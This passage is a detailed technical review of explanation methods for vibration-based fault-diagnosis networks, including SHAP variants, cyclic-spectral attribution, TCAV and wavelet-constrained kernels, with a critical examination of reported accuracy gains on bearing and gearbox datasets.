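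Designers of WPConvNet and WaveletKernelNet helped develop this post hoc tool, so Qian Chen is not the only researcher to have worked on both built-in designs and post hoc explanation. In the thesis, Chen is not fully satisfied with the repair, because the spectrum still comes from scores assigned to moments in time. A sharper time map therefore does not remove the ambiguity between the ringing and the interval.

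Sun and colleagues changed the Grad-CAM formula. According to Chen, they smoothed the gradients and removed both the ReLU and the averaging over positions. Removing the ReLU would let the third position in the earlier example keep its negative score, and removing the averaging would let a channel count for the class at one position and against it at another. On time-frequency images, the maps from Sun and colleagues' method were more concentrated on the fault components.

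A frequency activation map replaces the time axis with a frequency axis. This is easiest when the last layer summarises each channel by its energy. By Parseval's theorem, the energy of a signal is the same whether one adds up its squared values over time or the squared magnitudes of its spectrum. If the class score is a weighted sum of channel energies, with weights *w_kc*, then

$$z_c=\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac1T\sum_t A_k[t]^2=\sum_f\Big(\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{|\hat A_k(f)|^2}{T^2}\Big)$$

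where *Â_k* is the discrete Fourier transform of the channel's output. The expression in the large brackets is the exact contribution of frequency *f* to the score. A channel with weight 0.5 and energies of 3 at 3,900 Hz and 1 at 1,000 Hz contributes 1.5 and 0.5.

These are frequencies in the last layer, and they match those of the machine only if the earlier layers preserve them. Kim and colleagues designed a network with this in mind. According to Chen, they replaced the usual activation function with softsign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), and the usual pooling with global energy pooling, which gave clearer attributions in frequency. Like WPConvNet's soft threshold, softsign avoids the low-frequency component that a ReLU adds. Chen classifies the design as built-in because it changes the network before training. It therefore gives up a main attraction of the post hoc approach, which is that it can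 explain any finished network.

### Reading ordinary kernels as filters

Researchers can also analyse a finished network without producing a map for each decision. Borghesani and colleagues (2023) used Fourier analysis to explain one-dimensional networks. As Chen summarises it, they related convolution layers to filtering, activation layers to envelope extraction, and pooling layers to downsampling, and compared a typical network to a pyramid of frequency analyses. They checked this explanation on simulated signals and bearing recordings. *A feature extraction interpretability research of one-dimensional convolutional neural networks* (2026) also establishes a correspondence between such a network and classical spectral analysis.

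Wang and colleagues applied this kind of reading to networks that distinguish healthy bearings from those with an outer-race fault. They treated the highest peak in the first kernel's frequency response as the centre of an equivalent filter. They also left out activation functions, since max-pooling already makes the network nonlinear.

The effect of pooling depends on the frequency. If the pooling window covers at least one full cycle of a vibration, the maximum in each window follows the vibration's amplitude, so the output is roughly a downsampled envelope. At 25,600 samples a second, a window of 20 points covers a full cycle of anything above 1,280 Hz, which includes most resonances. The impacts repeat at 61.03 Hz, or about once every 420 points, so pooling leaves their repetition almost unchanged.

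Wang and colleagues compare the later layers to a zoom Fourier transform, which filters a signal, downsamples it and examines a narrower band at finer resolution. In their own data, the spectrum of the second layer's output for the faulty bearing had peaks at 59 Hz and its multiples, up to the seventh. The 59 Hz peak remained when they doubled the first pooling window. On the CWRU recordings, they found a peak at about 108 Hz; the theoretical value is 107.36 Hz.

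The fault frequency therefore reaches the later layers, but training may have contributed little to this. Pooling can extract the envelope of a faulty signal after many different kernels have filtered it, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with untrained kernels. A peak at that frequency in a layer's output also does not prove that the classifier uses it.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of network depth has a similar weakness. Their four-layer and five-layer networks both reached 100 per cent accuracy, while the six-layer network reached 93.86 per cent. They conclude that too many layers narrow the frequency range until it excludes the fault frequency, and they recommend adding layers only until the upper limit of the range is between one and three times that frequency. But the five-layer network's final range of 0 to 40 Hz also excludes the fault frequency of 61.03 Hz, and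 it still reached 100 per cent.

Downsampling without a suitable filter folds a frequency above the new limit down to a lower one rather than deleting it, so at 80 samples a second a 61.03 Hz component appears at 18.97 Hz. The six-layer network may have done worse simply because its classifier received only 12 values, compared with 44 in the five-layer network and 108 in the four-layer one.

Having a single kernel per layer also makes these networks much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. With many kernels, each channel in a deeper layer combines all the channels in the previous layer, and Wang and colleagues chose one kernel to avoid this.

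In a full-sized network, an engineer can read only the first layer this way, and most built-in designs constrain that same layer. This makes the two approaches more alike, although only the constraint guarantees the form of the kernels. With either approach, an engineer needs attribution to find out which frequency band decided a particular diagnosis. Chen demonstrated on the planetary gear system that attribution also works on constrained networks.

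## Post hoc explanation in frequencies and engineering concepts

Scores assigned to moments in time cannot show whether a network recognised an outer-race fault by its ringing or by the interval between impacts. To tell the two apart, someone has to change only one frequency in the signal and run the network again. Several groups have turned this test into explanation methods, mostly by adapting SHAP, which applies the Shapley value from game theory to machine learning.

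### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Write *v*(*S*) for what a subset *S* would earn on its own. By joining *S*, member *i* adds *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). This amount depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over all the orders in which the members could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{i\}}\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

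*U* is the whole group of *d* members and *s* is the number of members in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Suppose a network outputs a fault only if there is vibration in band A and in at least one of bands B and C. Its output is 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other subset. If the bands are added one at a time, in any order, one of them changes the output from 0 to 1.

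| Order of arrival | Band that changes the output |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Band A does so in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each.

*FreqLens* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The scores add up to the total (efficiency), and interchangeable features such as B and C get equal scores (symmetry). A feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero (null player), and when two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two models (linearity).

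A network cannot run with part of its input missing. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore fills in the missing features with values from other recordings, called the background, and averages the outputs. The value of a subset of features is the average output when those features come from the window being explained, minus the average output for the background alone.

SHAP can therefore assign a high value to a frequency at which the window has no vibration. Suppose the score for an outer-race fault is the vibration strength at the outer-race frequency, 107.55 Hz, minus the strength at the inner-race frequency, 162.45 Hz. Half the background windows have strengths of (1, 0) at these frequencies and the other half (0, 1), so the average background score is 0. An outer-race window with strengths of (1, 0) scores 1, and SHAP attributes 0.5 to each frequency, even though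 the window has no vibration at 162.45 Hz. This attribution is correct, because the absence of an inner-race signal did raise the score, but an engineer who assumes that every high SHAP value marks a vibration peak will misread the map.

### Moving the explanation into another domain

To get scores for frequencies from a network that takes raw vibration, the software first transforms the signal. This gives a representation *z*, such as the power at each frequency, and a remainder *r*, such as the phases, which it needs to rebuild the signal. It then attaches the inverse transform *T*⁻¹ to the front of the trained network *M*:

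$$\tilde M(z,r)=M\big(T^{-1}(z,r)\big)$$

The combined model takes frequencies as its input, so SHAP can score them directly. The network's weights do not change, and the original window produces the same output as before because transforming a signal and then inverting the transform returns the same signal.

The device also works with other attribution methods. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, combined it with integrated gradients and tested it on a network whose workings they knew because they had set its kernels by hand. One kernel passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other those above. The network had to tell waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. Attribution over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which did not explain the decision. Attribution over frequency highlighted only the 1 Hz component for one class and only the 4 Hz component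 for the other.

Their version also allows a more realistic reference signal than all zeros, such as the same recording with one component filtered out.

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* prefers SHAP on the grounds that domain transforms can disrupt gradients. Whether they do depends on the representation. If *z* is the power at a frequency, rebuilding the signal requires its square root, whose slope grows without bound as the power approaches zero. Kechris and colleagues avoid the square root by using the complex Fourier coefficients directly.

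The choice of domain can change the explanation. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) uses the uncertainty principle, which states that a signal and its Fourier transform cannot both be narrow. If the time and frequency attribution maps for the same decision are together narrower than this limit allows, they cannot be the same explanation expressed in two domains. The paper reports such cases for various networks and attribution methods, and concludes that explaining a model in only one domain can mislead.

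### Frequency and time-frequency versions

Herwig and Borghesani developed the frequency and time-frequency versions of SHAP for fault diagnosis in 2023, according to *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*. The frequency version scores the power at each frequency. The time-frequency version does this separately for successive moments, so it can also show when a band mattered.

A simple signal shows what a frequency map leaves to the engineer. Let a 3,900 Hz vibration swell and fade 107.55 times a second:

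$$x(t)=\big(1+\tfrac12\cos 2\pi f_m t\big)\cos 2\pi f_c t$$

The signal's spectrum has a peak of height 1 at 3,900 Hz and two of height 0.25, at 3,792.45 and 4,007.55 Hz. The peaks are 107.55 Hz apart, but there is no peak at 107.55 Hz itself. The frequency version scores the three peaks separately, so the engineer has to notice their spacing. In the time-frequency version, the engineer has to measure the interval between highlighted bursts.

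Frequency scores can be enough when the fault changes the strength of a known component. Herwig, Borghesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection with Neural Networks for Gear Condition Monitoring*, ran a pair of gears for 3.25 million cycles and trained a network on the first 15 per cent of the recordings, when the gears were still healthy. The network's input was a spectrum with 51 multiples of the shaft rate, so they needed no inverse transform. SHAP spread the importance fairly evenly on the healthy recordings, but on the later ones it gave most of it to the 19th multiple, the rate at which the 19-tooth input gear meshes.

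This result makes physical sense because evenly distributed tooth wear mainly affects the first few multiples of the mesh frequency. The average spectra of the early and late recordings also differed mainly at the 19th multiple. SHAP therefore confirmed that the network used the obvious symptom, but an engineer could have found that symptom without SHAP.

### The envelope version

For bearings, engineers usually look at the envelope spectrum, where the impact rate has its own peak. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, attribute decisions to the frequencies in this spectrum. They use the Hilbert transform to split the signal into an envelope *a*(*t*) and a phase θ(*t*), so that *x*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) cos θ(*t*). The Fourier transform of the envelope is the representation, and the phase is the remainder:

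$$\tilde M(z;\theta)=M\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)\cos\theta\big)$$

Keeping the phase fixed during attribution makes the inverse transform linear. The software can therefore treat the transform as one more layer without a bias term, and any attribution method for neural networks will work.

For the signal above, *z* has one component at zero and another at 107.55 Hz. Removing the second leaves a steady 3,900 Hz vibration. If the network still classifies the signal as an outer-race fault, the impact rate was not necessary for that diagnosis. A Fourier transform of time scores could not test this.

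Decker and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and an LSTM, which reads a signal step by step, to detect outer-race faults in the Paderborn recordings. They trained the networks using only artificial damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute. For comparison, they built a simple detector that raises an alarm when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the outer-race frequency and its multiples. Every network found more than 99 per cent of the faults in the training data, but on bearings with real wear the convolutional network found 96 per cent of the faults, the LSTM 81 per cent and the fully connected network 64 per cent.

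The researchers then measured what share of each network's attribution fell on the outer-race frequency and its multiples, allowing a deviation of 2 per cent. To avoid depending on one method, they repeated this with integrated gradients, two Shapley-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple model around each decision. Among faults that the simple detector could find, the convolutional network had the highest share, followed by the LSTM. The order was the same on the real faults. For one real fault, the convolutional network relied mainly on the peak at the outer-race frequency, while the fully connected network relied on unrelated peaks and missed the fault.

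With only three networks, two rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The measure also covers only evidence in the envelope. Because the phase stays fixed, the carrier receives no score, so a network could rely mostly on the carrier and still have a high share. All the networks had much lower shares on faults that the simple detector missed, which suggests that they used other evidence there.

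At 900 revolutions per minute, the convolutional network found only 58 per cent of the real faults. The simple detector found 84 per cent, though with more false alarms and a threshold tuned separately to each dataset. The fault frequency falls in proportion to the speed, and the detector adjusts for this automatically. The network was trained at a single speed, so its training did not require it to learn this relation.

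### Separating carrier from modulation

The frequency version scores carriers and the envelope version scores modulation frequencies, but neither shows which carrier goes with which modulation. Chen and colleagues designed CS-SHAP to score each combination in the cyclic-spectral domain, which has one axis for carriers and another for modulation frequencies.

The first step is a short-time Fourier transform. It slides a short weighting function *w* along the signal and takes the spectrum at each position *t*:

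$$X(f,t)=\int x(t+\tau)\,w(\tau)\,e^{-2\pi i f\tau}\,d\tau$$

The squared magnitude |*X*(*f*, *t*)|² is the power near frequency *f* at time *t*. If impacts excite that frequency, the power rises and falls at the impact rate. A second Fourier transform, taken over time, finds that rate:

$$C(f,\alpha)=\int |X(f,t)|^2\,e^{-2\pi i\alpha t}\,dt$$

Here *f* is the carrier frequency and α is the modulation frequency. For the swelling 3,900 Hz vibration, the power at the carrier is proportional to

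$$\big(1+\tfrac12\cos 2\pi f_m t\big)^2=1.125+\cos 2\pi f_m t+0.125\cos 4\pi f_m t$$

as long as the weighting function is much shorter than one cycle of the modulation. The map therefore has a strong peak at the pair (3,900 Hz, 107.55 Hz), a weak one at twice the modulation frequency, and a peak at zero for the average power. In effect, the calculation performs envelope analysis in every frequency band at once. CS-SHAP uses |*C*(*f*, α)|² as its features and keeps the phases from both transforms to rebuild the signal.

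In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, the number of features for a window of 2,000 points varies greatly between versions. The phases and other remainders add one to four features.

| Version | What each feature measures | Features | What the engineer must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | power at one frequency | 1,001 | the modulation, from the spacing of peaks |
| Time-frequency | power at one frequency and moment | 5,330 | the modulation, from the timing of bursts |
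| Envelope | power at one modulation frequency | 120 | the carrier |
| Cyclic-spectral | power at one pair of carrier and modulation frequencies | 2,678 | when the impacts occurred |

The CWRU recordings show why the pairing matters. The strongest components in three of the conditions, at 30 turns a second, are as follows.

| Condition | Modulation frequency | Carrier frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | a multiple of the shaft rate |
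| Healthy | 120 Hz | 4.15 kHz |
| Inner-race fault | none | 1.46 kHz |
| Inner-race fault | 162.45 Hz | 2.74 and 3.54 kHz |
| Outer-race fault | 107.55 Hz | 2.87 and 3.40 kHz |

The notation in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* swaps the names of the two frequencies. The units show which is which, since the impact rates are in hertz and the resonances in kilohertz.

The inner- and outer-race faults look much alike in a frequency map because their peaks cover overlapping ranges. The inner-race carrier at 2.74 kHz has side peaks at about 2.58 and 2.90 kHz, and the outer-race carrier at 2.87 kHz has them at about 2.76 and 2.98 kHz. A highlighted region around 2.8 kHz could therefore belong to either fault. An envelope map separates the two faults easily, but it has no peak for the steady 1.46 kHz vibration, even if the network relies on that vibration.

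The cyclic-spectral map needs both axes here because its 26 carrier frequencies, which span 6 kHz in steps of 240 Hz, are too widely spaced to separate 2.74 from 2.87 kHz. Its modulation steps are only about 6 Hz, which is fine enough to separate 107.55 from 162.45 Hz clearly. Finer carrier steps would require a longer weighting function, and a function longer than the interval between impacts would smooth out the modulation.

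A helical gearbox is the clearest example of shared frequencies. Its drive gear rotates at 30 Hz, its driven gear at 7.683 Hz, and their teeth mesh at 630 Hz.

| Condition | Modulation frequency | Carrier frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 630 Hz |
| Healthy | 60 Hz | 1,260 Hz |
| Wear | 7.683 Hz | 1,260 Hz |
| Pitting | 7.683 and 30 Hz | 630 Hz |
| Tooth crack | 7.683 Hz | 1,100 and 2,100 Hz |

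All three faults have the same modulation frequency of 7.683 Hz, so a peak there in an envelope map cannot distinguish them. A frequency map separates the faults by their carriers, but a healthy gearbox also vibrates at 630 and 1,260 Hz. An engineer who saw 630 Hz highlighted would have to inspect side peaks less than 8 Hz away to tell pitting from normal meshing. Only the carrier and modulation frequencies together identify each condition directly. The text of *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* gives wear and pitting as an example of a shared carrier, but in its own list they share a modulation frequency.

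Another component listed for the healthy gearbox, with a carrier of 30 Hz and a modulation of 60 Hz, is probably a steady 30 Hz vibration. With carrier steps of 100 Hz, the weighting function lasts only about 10 milliseconds, less than a third of one 30 Hz cycle. The measured power therefore rises and falls twice per cycle, even though the vibration's strength is constant. For this reason, engineers should be wary of cyclic-spectral peaks whose carrier is slower than the modulation.

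### The cost of SHAP and a shortcut

Exact Shapley values require running the network on every subset of features, and 1,001 features have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. In practice, the software adds the features in a few random orders and averages each feature's contribution across them. It can also group neighbouring features into patches and score each patch as one feature.

SHEP replaces the sampled orders with two subsets per feature. It measures how much the output falls when the feature is removed from the explained window, and how much the output rises when the feature alone is added to the background. The score is the average of the two:

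$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{SHEP}}=\tfrac12\big[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

Removing a feature mainly shows the importance of vibration that the window contains, while adding one mainly shows the importance of vibration that it lacks, because the added feature replaces a component in background recordings of other faults. Simpler methods that only mask or rescale parts of the window do not show the importance of absent vibration. In the gearbox tests, for example, they did not show that the absence of pitting's 630 Hz component counted towards a diagnosis of wear.

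The table gives the measured time to explain one window. SHAP used five random orders, and both methods used 15 background windows.

| Version | Fine patches: features | SHAP | SHEP | Coarse patches: features | SHAP | SHEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 335 | 61.3 s | 11.6 s | 22 | 18.2 s | 0.38 s |
| Envelope | 124 | 23.4 s | 2.4 s | 12 | 18.5 s | 0.23 s |
| Time-frequency | 1,067 | 783.9 s | 162.5 s | 78 | 46.9 s | 3.6 s |
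| Cyclic-spectral | 912 | 656.9 s | 130.2 s | 65 | 50.6 s | 3.4 s |

With fine patches, SHEP is about five times as fast as SHAP in three of the versions, as expected when one pass replaces five. In the cyclic-spectral version, SHEP runs the network about 27,000 times, compared with 137,000 for SHAP. The larger gains with coarse patches are partly due to the SHAP software. SHAP's running time for the frequency version stays near 18 seconds whether there are 168 features or 22, so something other than the number of features must be limiting its speed.

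*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* says these speeds make real-time explanation feasible. But the timed windows last 0.2 seconds, and even the coarsest cyclic-spectral explanation takes 17 times as long. A monitoring system could explain an occasional alarm at that speed but not every window. Coarse patches also lose the detail that makes the cyclic-spectral version useful. On the CWRU recordings, each patch would span about 960 Hz of carrier frequency and 70 Hz of modulation frequency. The inner- and outer-race fault frequencies are only 55 Hz apart, so they could fall into the same patch, depending on where the boundaries lie.

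The shortcut can also miss evidence. In the three-band example, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, while adding A alone to the background has no effect, so A gets 1/2. Removing B has no effect because C is still there, and adding B alone has no effect because A is missing, so B gets 0. C gets 0 for the same reason. An engineer would conclude that the network ignores both B and C, although it needs at least one of them to report a fault.

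This error arises when the network requires something else in addition to B or C. If it required only B or C, adding either to the background would trigger the output, and SHEP would correctly give each band a value of 1/2. The error could occur with bearings, because the outer-race fault in the CWRU recordings excites two resonances. A network might require either resonance together with low vibration at the inner-race frequency.

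The published evaluation cannot rule out such errors. It compares SHEP's scores with SHAP's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. On the CWRU recordings, most similarities exceeded 0.8. But in the three-band example, SHEP's scores of (1/2, 0, 0) and the Shapley values of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) have a similarity of 0.94, even though SHEP misses two of the three bands. The SHAP scores were also estimates, from five random orders. High similarity shows only that SHEP agrees with SHAP, so SHEP would share any error in SHAP's account of the network.

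### Testing for an engineering concept

An engineer may want to know not only which frequencies mattered but also whether a network responds to something more specific, such as impacts at the outer-race rate. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) adapted TCAV, a method from image recognition, to answer such questions. TCAV tests how sensitive a network is to a concept that people define through examples, such as stripes in pictures of zebras.

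The researchers simulated each example as a train of decaying resonances with added noise. In the positive examples, the impacts repeat at the outer-race frequency, while the resonance frequency, decay, amplitude and other settings vary. The only difference in the negative examples is that the repetition rate is also random. Comparing the two sets therefore isolates the modulation frequency, whereas in real recordings the carrier may also change with the fault.

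The software feeds both sets through the trained network and records the outputs of the layer before the last. It then fits a flat boundary between the two sets of outputs. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the positive examples, is the concept activation vector *u*. For a real window *x* whose layer outputs are *a*, the sensitivity of class *c* is

$$S_c(x)=\nabla_a F_c(x)\cdot u$$

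where *F_c* is the class score. With two neurons, a vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Making the concept slightly more present would raise the score. The final TCAV score is the share of windows with a positive sensitivity.

The method works only if a flat boundary can separate the two sets. Decker and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CWRU and Paderborn recordings and found clear separation in only two, ResNet and DenseNet, which both have connections that skip layers. All five classified the CWRU recordings accurately, so a network can do well without representing the impact rate in this simple form.

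On the CWRU recordings, DenseNet had higher TCAV scores than ResNet for every fault and speed, although their accuracy was almost identical. The researchers would therefore choose DenseNet for real machines. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a network that responds weakly to the concept in every window scores higher than one that responds strongly in most of them.

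For networks trained on Paderborn's artificially damaged bearings, most scores were around 50 per cent or well below. The networks could represent the impact rate but mostly used other patterns to classify. In the envelope study, however, a convolutional network trained on artificial Paderborn faults relied on the outer-race frequency. The two findings are compatible because the architectures differed and the envelope study's network only had to separate outer-race faults from healthy bearings.

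On bearings with real wear, DenseNet's concept scores were about 80 per cent for outer-race faults and much lower for inner-race faults. The model was also less accurate on inner-race faults, correctly identifying 772 of 1,289 windows (60 per cent), compared with 1,013 of 1,136 outer-race windows (89 per cent). However, the researchers already had the test results, and a single match cannot show that low concept scores generally predict weaknesses.

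TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks to simulate. If a network relied on an unexpected resonance, TCAV would give the impact rate a low score without showing what the network used instead. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) searches for concepts automatically. It collects the network's internal outputs at each moment across many windows and groups similar ones into candidate concepts, choosing the number of groups from the data.

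To identify what a concept consists of, CENDRe measures how close a window's internal outputs are to the concept's group and how far they are from the other groups. It then traces the gradient of this measure back through the network and an inverse Fourier transform. Frequencies where more power would strengthen the concept receive high values. A separate score estimates how much each concept affects each fault class.

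On CWRU and a second set of bearing recordings, the method found frequency bands that include the characteristic fault frequencies. Holzapfel and colleagues present this as evidence engineers can use to assess a network. But a band that includes a fault frequency such as 107.55 Hz may also include multiples of the shaft rate, and the network might be using those instead. An engineer could check by removing only the fault frequency from the recordings and running the network again.

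## Does built-in interpretability cost accuracy?

In the CS-SHAP paper, Chen and colleagues argue that built-in constraints limit how far a network can be improved. But the wavelet networks of Li, Zhao and colleagues and the time-frequency networks (TFNs) of Chen, Wang and colleagues beat ordinary networks in every test their designers published. The TFN paper warns that earlier built-in designs, including WaveletKernelNet, may lose accuracy and generalise poorly, but WaveletKernelNet beat the ordinary backbone in all three of that paper's experiments.

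Published scores show no loss of accuracy when the constraint suits the signal. It is much less clear that the constraint causes the reported gains in accuracy, or that they would hold for a bearing that was not in the training data.

### WaveletKernelNet on bearings and gears

Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with constrained kernels of 16 weights. They tested the modified network on tapered roller bearings (healthy or with one of six kinds of damage), on helical gears with wear or cracks, and on bevel gears in a turboprop engine. The engine ran at three speeds, and they trained and tested separately at each. They compared the modified network with the original and with one whose kernels were plain sine waves. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

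| Test | Laplace | Morlet | Mexican hat | Ordinary | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings, 1,200 rpm | 99.91 | 92.85 | 92.61 | 89.59 | 86.72 |
| Helical gears | 97.59 | 95.15 | 94.72 | 83.45 | 77.21 |
| Bevel gears, 500 rpm | 98.85 | 87.48 | 87.86 | 80.58 | 86.41 |
| Bevel gears, 2,000 rpm | 98.65 | 97.98 | 95.20 | 94.58 | 88.92 |
| Bevel gears, 3,900 rpm | 99.42 | 94.89 | 96.25 | 91.97 | 81.49 |

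Every wavelet kernel scored higher than the ordinary network, but the sine kernels scored lower in four tests out of five, by as much as 10 points. A constraint can therefore reduce accuracy if the designer picks the wrong shape. On the bearings, the choice of shape also mattered more than whether there was a constraint, since the Laplace kernels scored 7 points higher than the Morlet kernels, which scored 3 points higher than the ordinary ones.

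The ordinary network's averages may hide a few failed training runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged the bearing scores over 20 runs and used the same settings for the helical gears. They list a variance beside each average but give no units. For the helical gears, it is 0.081 for the ordinary network and 0 for the wavelet networks. One of the 1,687 test windows is worth 0.06 percentage points, so if the variances are in squared percentage points, a variance that rounds to zero would mean that nearly all 20 wavelet networks made exactly the same number of errors, which is hard to believe. If the variances were instead computed from accuracies between 0 and 1, the ordinary network's standard deviation was 28 points, and at least one run must have scored below 55 per cent.

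Three runs stuck at chance (14 per cent with seven classes) and 17 runs at about 96 per cent would give the published average and nearly the published variance. This split is a reconstruction, and other mixtures of good and bad runs would also fit. If it is roughly right, the wavelet layer mainly made training more reliable. An engineer who trains several networks and keeps the best on validation data would gain no accuracy from the Morlet version on these gears and about two percentage points from the Laplace version.

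### How much of TFN's gain comes from the constraint

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. Their layer sits in front of a complete backbone, which makes the network deeper. To control for this, they included a version with an extra ordinary layer in the same place. They also tested SincNet, WaveletKernelNet and W-CNN, whose kernels start as wavelets but can change weight by weight during training.

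On the harder CWRU signals, recorded at 48,000 samples a second, TFN came close to 100 per cent accuracy with 64 or 128 channels. With 16 channels it did about as well as the other constrained networks. On a planetary gearbox, with added noise as strong as the signal, the backbone reached 97.8 per cent, which left little room for other networks to improve on it.

The aerospace bearing data, from a flywheel test rig, show the clearest differences in accuracy between the networks. They cover five conditions and include 2,000 test windows, again with noise as strong as the signal.

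| Network | Accuracy | Errors in 2,000 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 87.3% | 254 |
| Backbone with an extra ordinary layer | about 93% | about 140 |
| SincNet, 128 channels | 96.7% | 66 |
| TFN with STTF kernels, 128 channels | 98.3% | 34 |

TFN was 11 points more accurate than the backbone, but adding an unconstrained layer alone accounted for nearly 6 of those points, so about half of the gain came from depth. The other half still cut the remaining errors by three quarters.

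Even that half may come from longer kernels rather than the constraint. An STTF kernel with 128 channels has 255 weights, while the backbone's first kernels have 15. At this rig's 25,600 samples a second, a kernel with 255 weights can separate frequencies about 100 Hz apart, and one with 15 weights only about 1,700 Hz apart. The test isolates the effect of the constraint only if the kernels in the extra ordinary layer were as long as the STTF kernels.

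W-CNN's kernels start as wavelets but have no guaranteed form after training. Even so, Chen, Wang and colleagues place its accuracy in the same group as that of SincNet and WaveletKernelNet on all three machines. Much of the benefit credited to keeping kernels as wavelets may therefore come from starting with them. W-CNN would then suit an engineer who needs only accuracy, especially as it also takes little computation to train, but the engineer could no longer read its kernels from two parameters.

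The researchers then put their 128-channel layer in front of three well-known architectures and trained them on CWRU recordings made at the highest load.

| Backbone | Alone | With chirplet layer | With STTF layer | With Morlet layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.02% | 94.25% | 95.71% | 98.96% |
| AlexNet | 97.32% | 97.84% | 98.27% | 99.89% |
| ResNet | 97.74% | 98.79% | 99.58% | 99.96% |

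The layer raised the accuracy of every backbone, and the weakest gained the most. LeNet with a Morlet layer beat a plain ResNet. The comparison doesn't include backbones with an ordinary layer added instead, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the extra depth.

The table gives some evidence against the claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged the chirplet layer the easiest to interpret and the Morlet layer the hardest, but accuracy followed the reverse order on all three backbones. On LeNet, the Morlet layer was 4.7 points more accurate than the chirplet layer. Kernel length could also explain this difference, since the Morlet kernels are about ten times as long. The chirplet layer was still more accurate than the ordinary network.

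### Sine kernels in the two papers

Kernels built from sine waves usually came last in the WaveletKernelNet paper but did well in the TFN paper. The "SinCNN" of Li, Zhao and colleagues differs from SincNet despite the similar name. It uses a plain sine wave over 16 weights, cut off abruptly at both ends, whereas SincNet's kernels are tapered. At the bearing rig's 96,000 samples a second, 16 weights can only separate frequencies at least 6,000 Hz apart, so a sine kernel that short could hardly act as a selective filter.

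TFN's tapered STTF kernel is also built from sine waves, and it slightly outperformed the chirplet and Morlet kernels overall on the CWRU recordings. A kernel built from sine waves can evidently work if it is long enough and tapers.

This weakens Li, Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the Laplace wavelet ranks first because it looks like an impact. When Chen, Wang and colleagues retested the Laplace version on CWRU data, it learned more slowly than both SincNet and the Morlet version. They placed the wavelet layer in front of the backbone instead of replacing the first layer, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But a designer should not expect the Laplace wavelet's 7-point lead to carry over to another network and machine.

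### Small training sets and training time

Labelled faults are scarce in industry, and a constrained layer should work well with small training sets because it has less to learn. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 64 channels on between 5 and 300 CWRU windows per class. With 5 windows per class, TFN reached nearly 75 per cent accuracy and the others stayed below 65. With 50, TFN was close to 100 per cent and led by about 5 points, and with 300 it led by 1 or 2 points.

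The networks also got less training on the smallest sets. The number of passes through the data (epochs) was 15,000 divided by the number of windows per class, capped at 300, so the cap reduced training when there were fewer than 50 windows per class. With 5 per class, a network was trained on 1,500 examples of each class, counting repeats, instead of 15,000. This puts a slow-learning network at a disadvantage even if it would have learned as much with more training. The result at 50 windows per class is better evidence because the cap didn't reduce training there.

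Both groups also report that their networks converge faster. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to having fewer parameters, which seems an unlikely cause when the whole network has only 3 per cent fewer. More importantly, each training epoch takes much longer for a constrained network. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this extra time, which they say earlier papers barely mention.

| Network | Training time on CWRU |
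|---|---|
| Backbone, with or without an extra ordinary layer | about 22 s |
| W-CNN | about 30 s |
| SincNet and WaveletKernelNet, 128 channels | about 350 s |
| TFN, 128 channels | about 400 s |

A TFN with 128 channels completes fewer than three epochs in the time the backbone takes to complete all 50. The convergence curves come from networks with 64 channels, which train faster, so the table cannot be used to tell which network reaches a given accuracy sooner. It does show that a network that needs fewer epochs may not take less time to train.

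Training a single network for 400 seconds is no obstacle, but careful testing requires training many, and 100 runs take about 11 hours instead of 37 minutes. The extra computation ends with training, because the finished kernels are fixed lists of weights that the software no longer has to rebuild from a formula at every step. Post hoc explanation adds no training time but requires extra computation for every window explained.

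### Testing on the bearings used for training

Li, Zhao and colleagues cut two minutes of vibration per condition into windows of 1,000 points and assigned 80 per cent of them at random to training. Although the windows do not overlap, 96 per cent of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, recorded from the same bearing, mounted the same way, milliseconds earlier or later.

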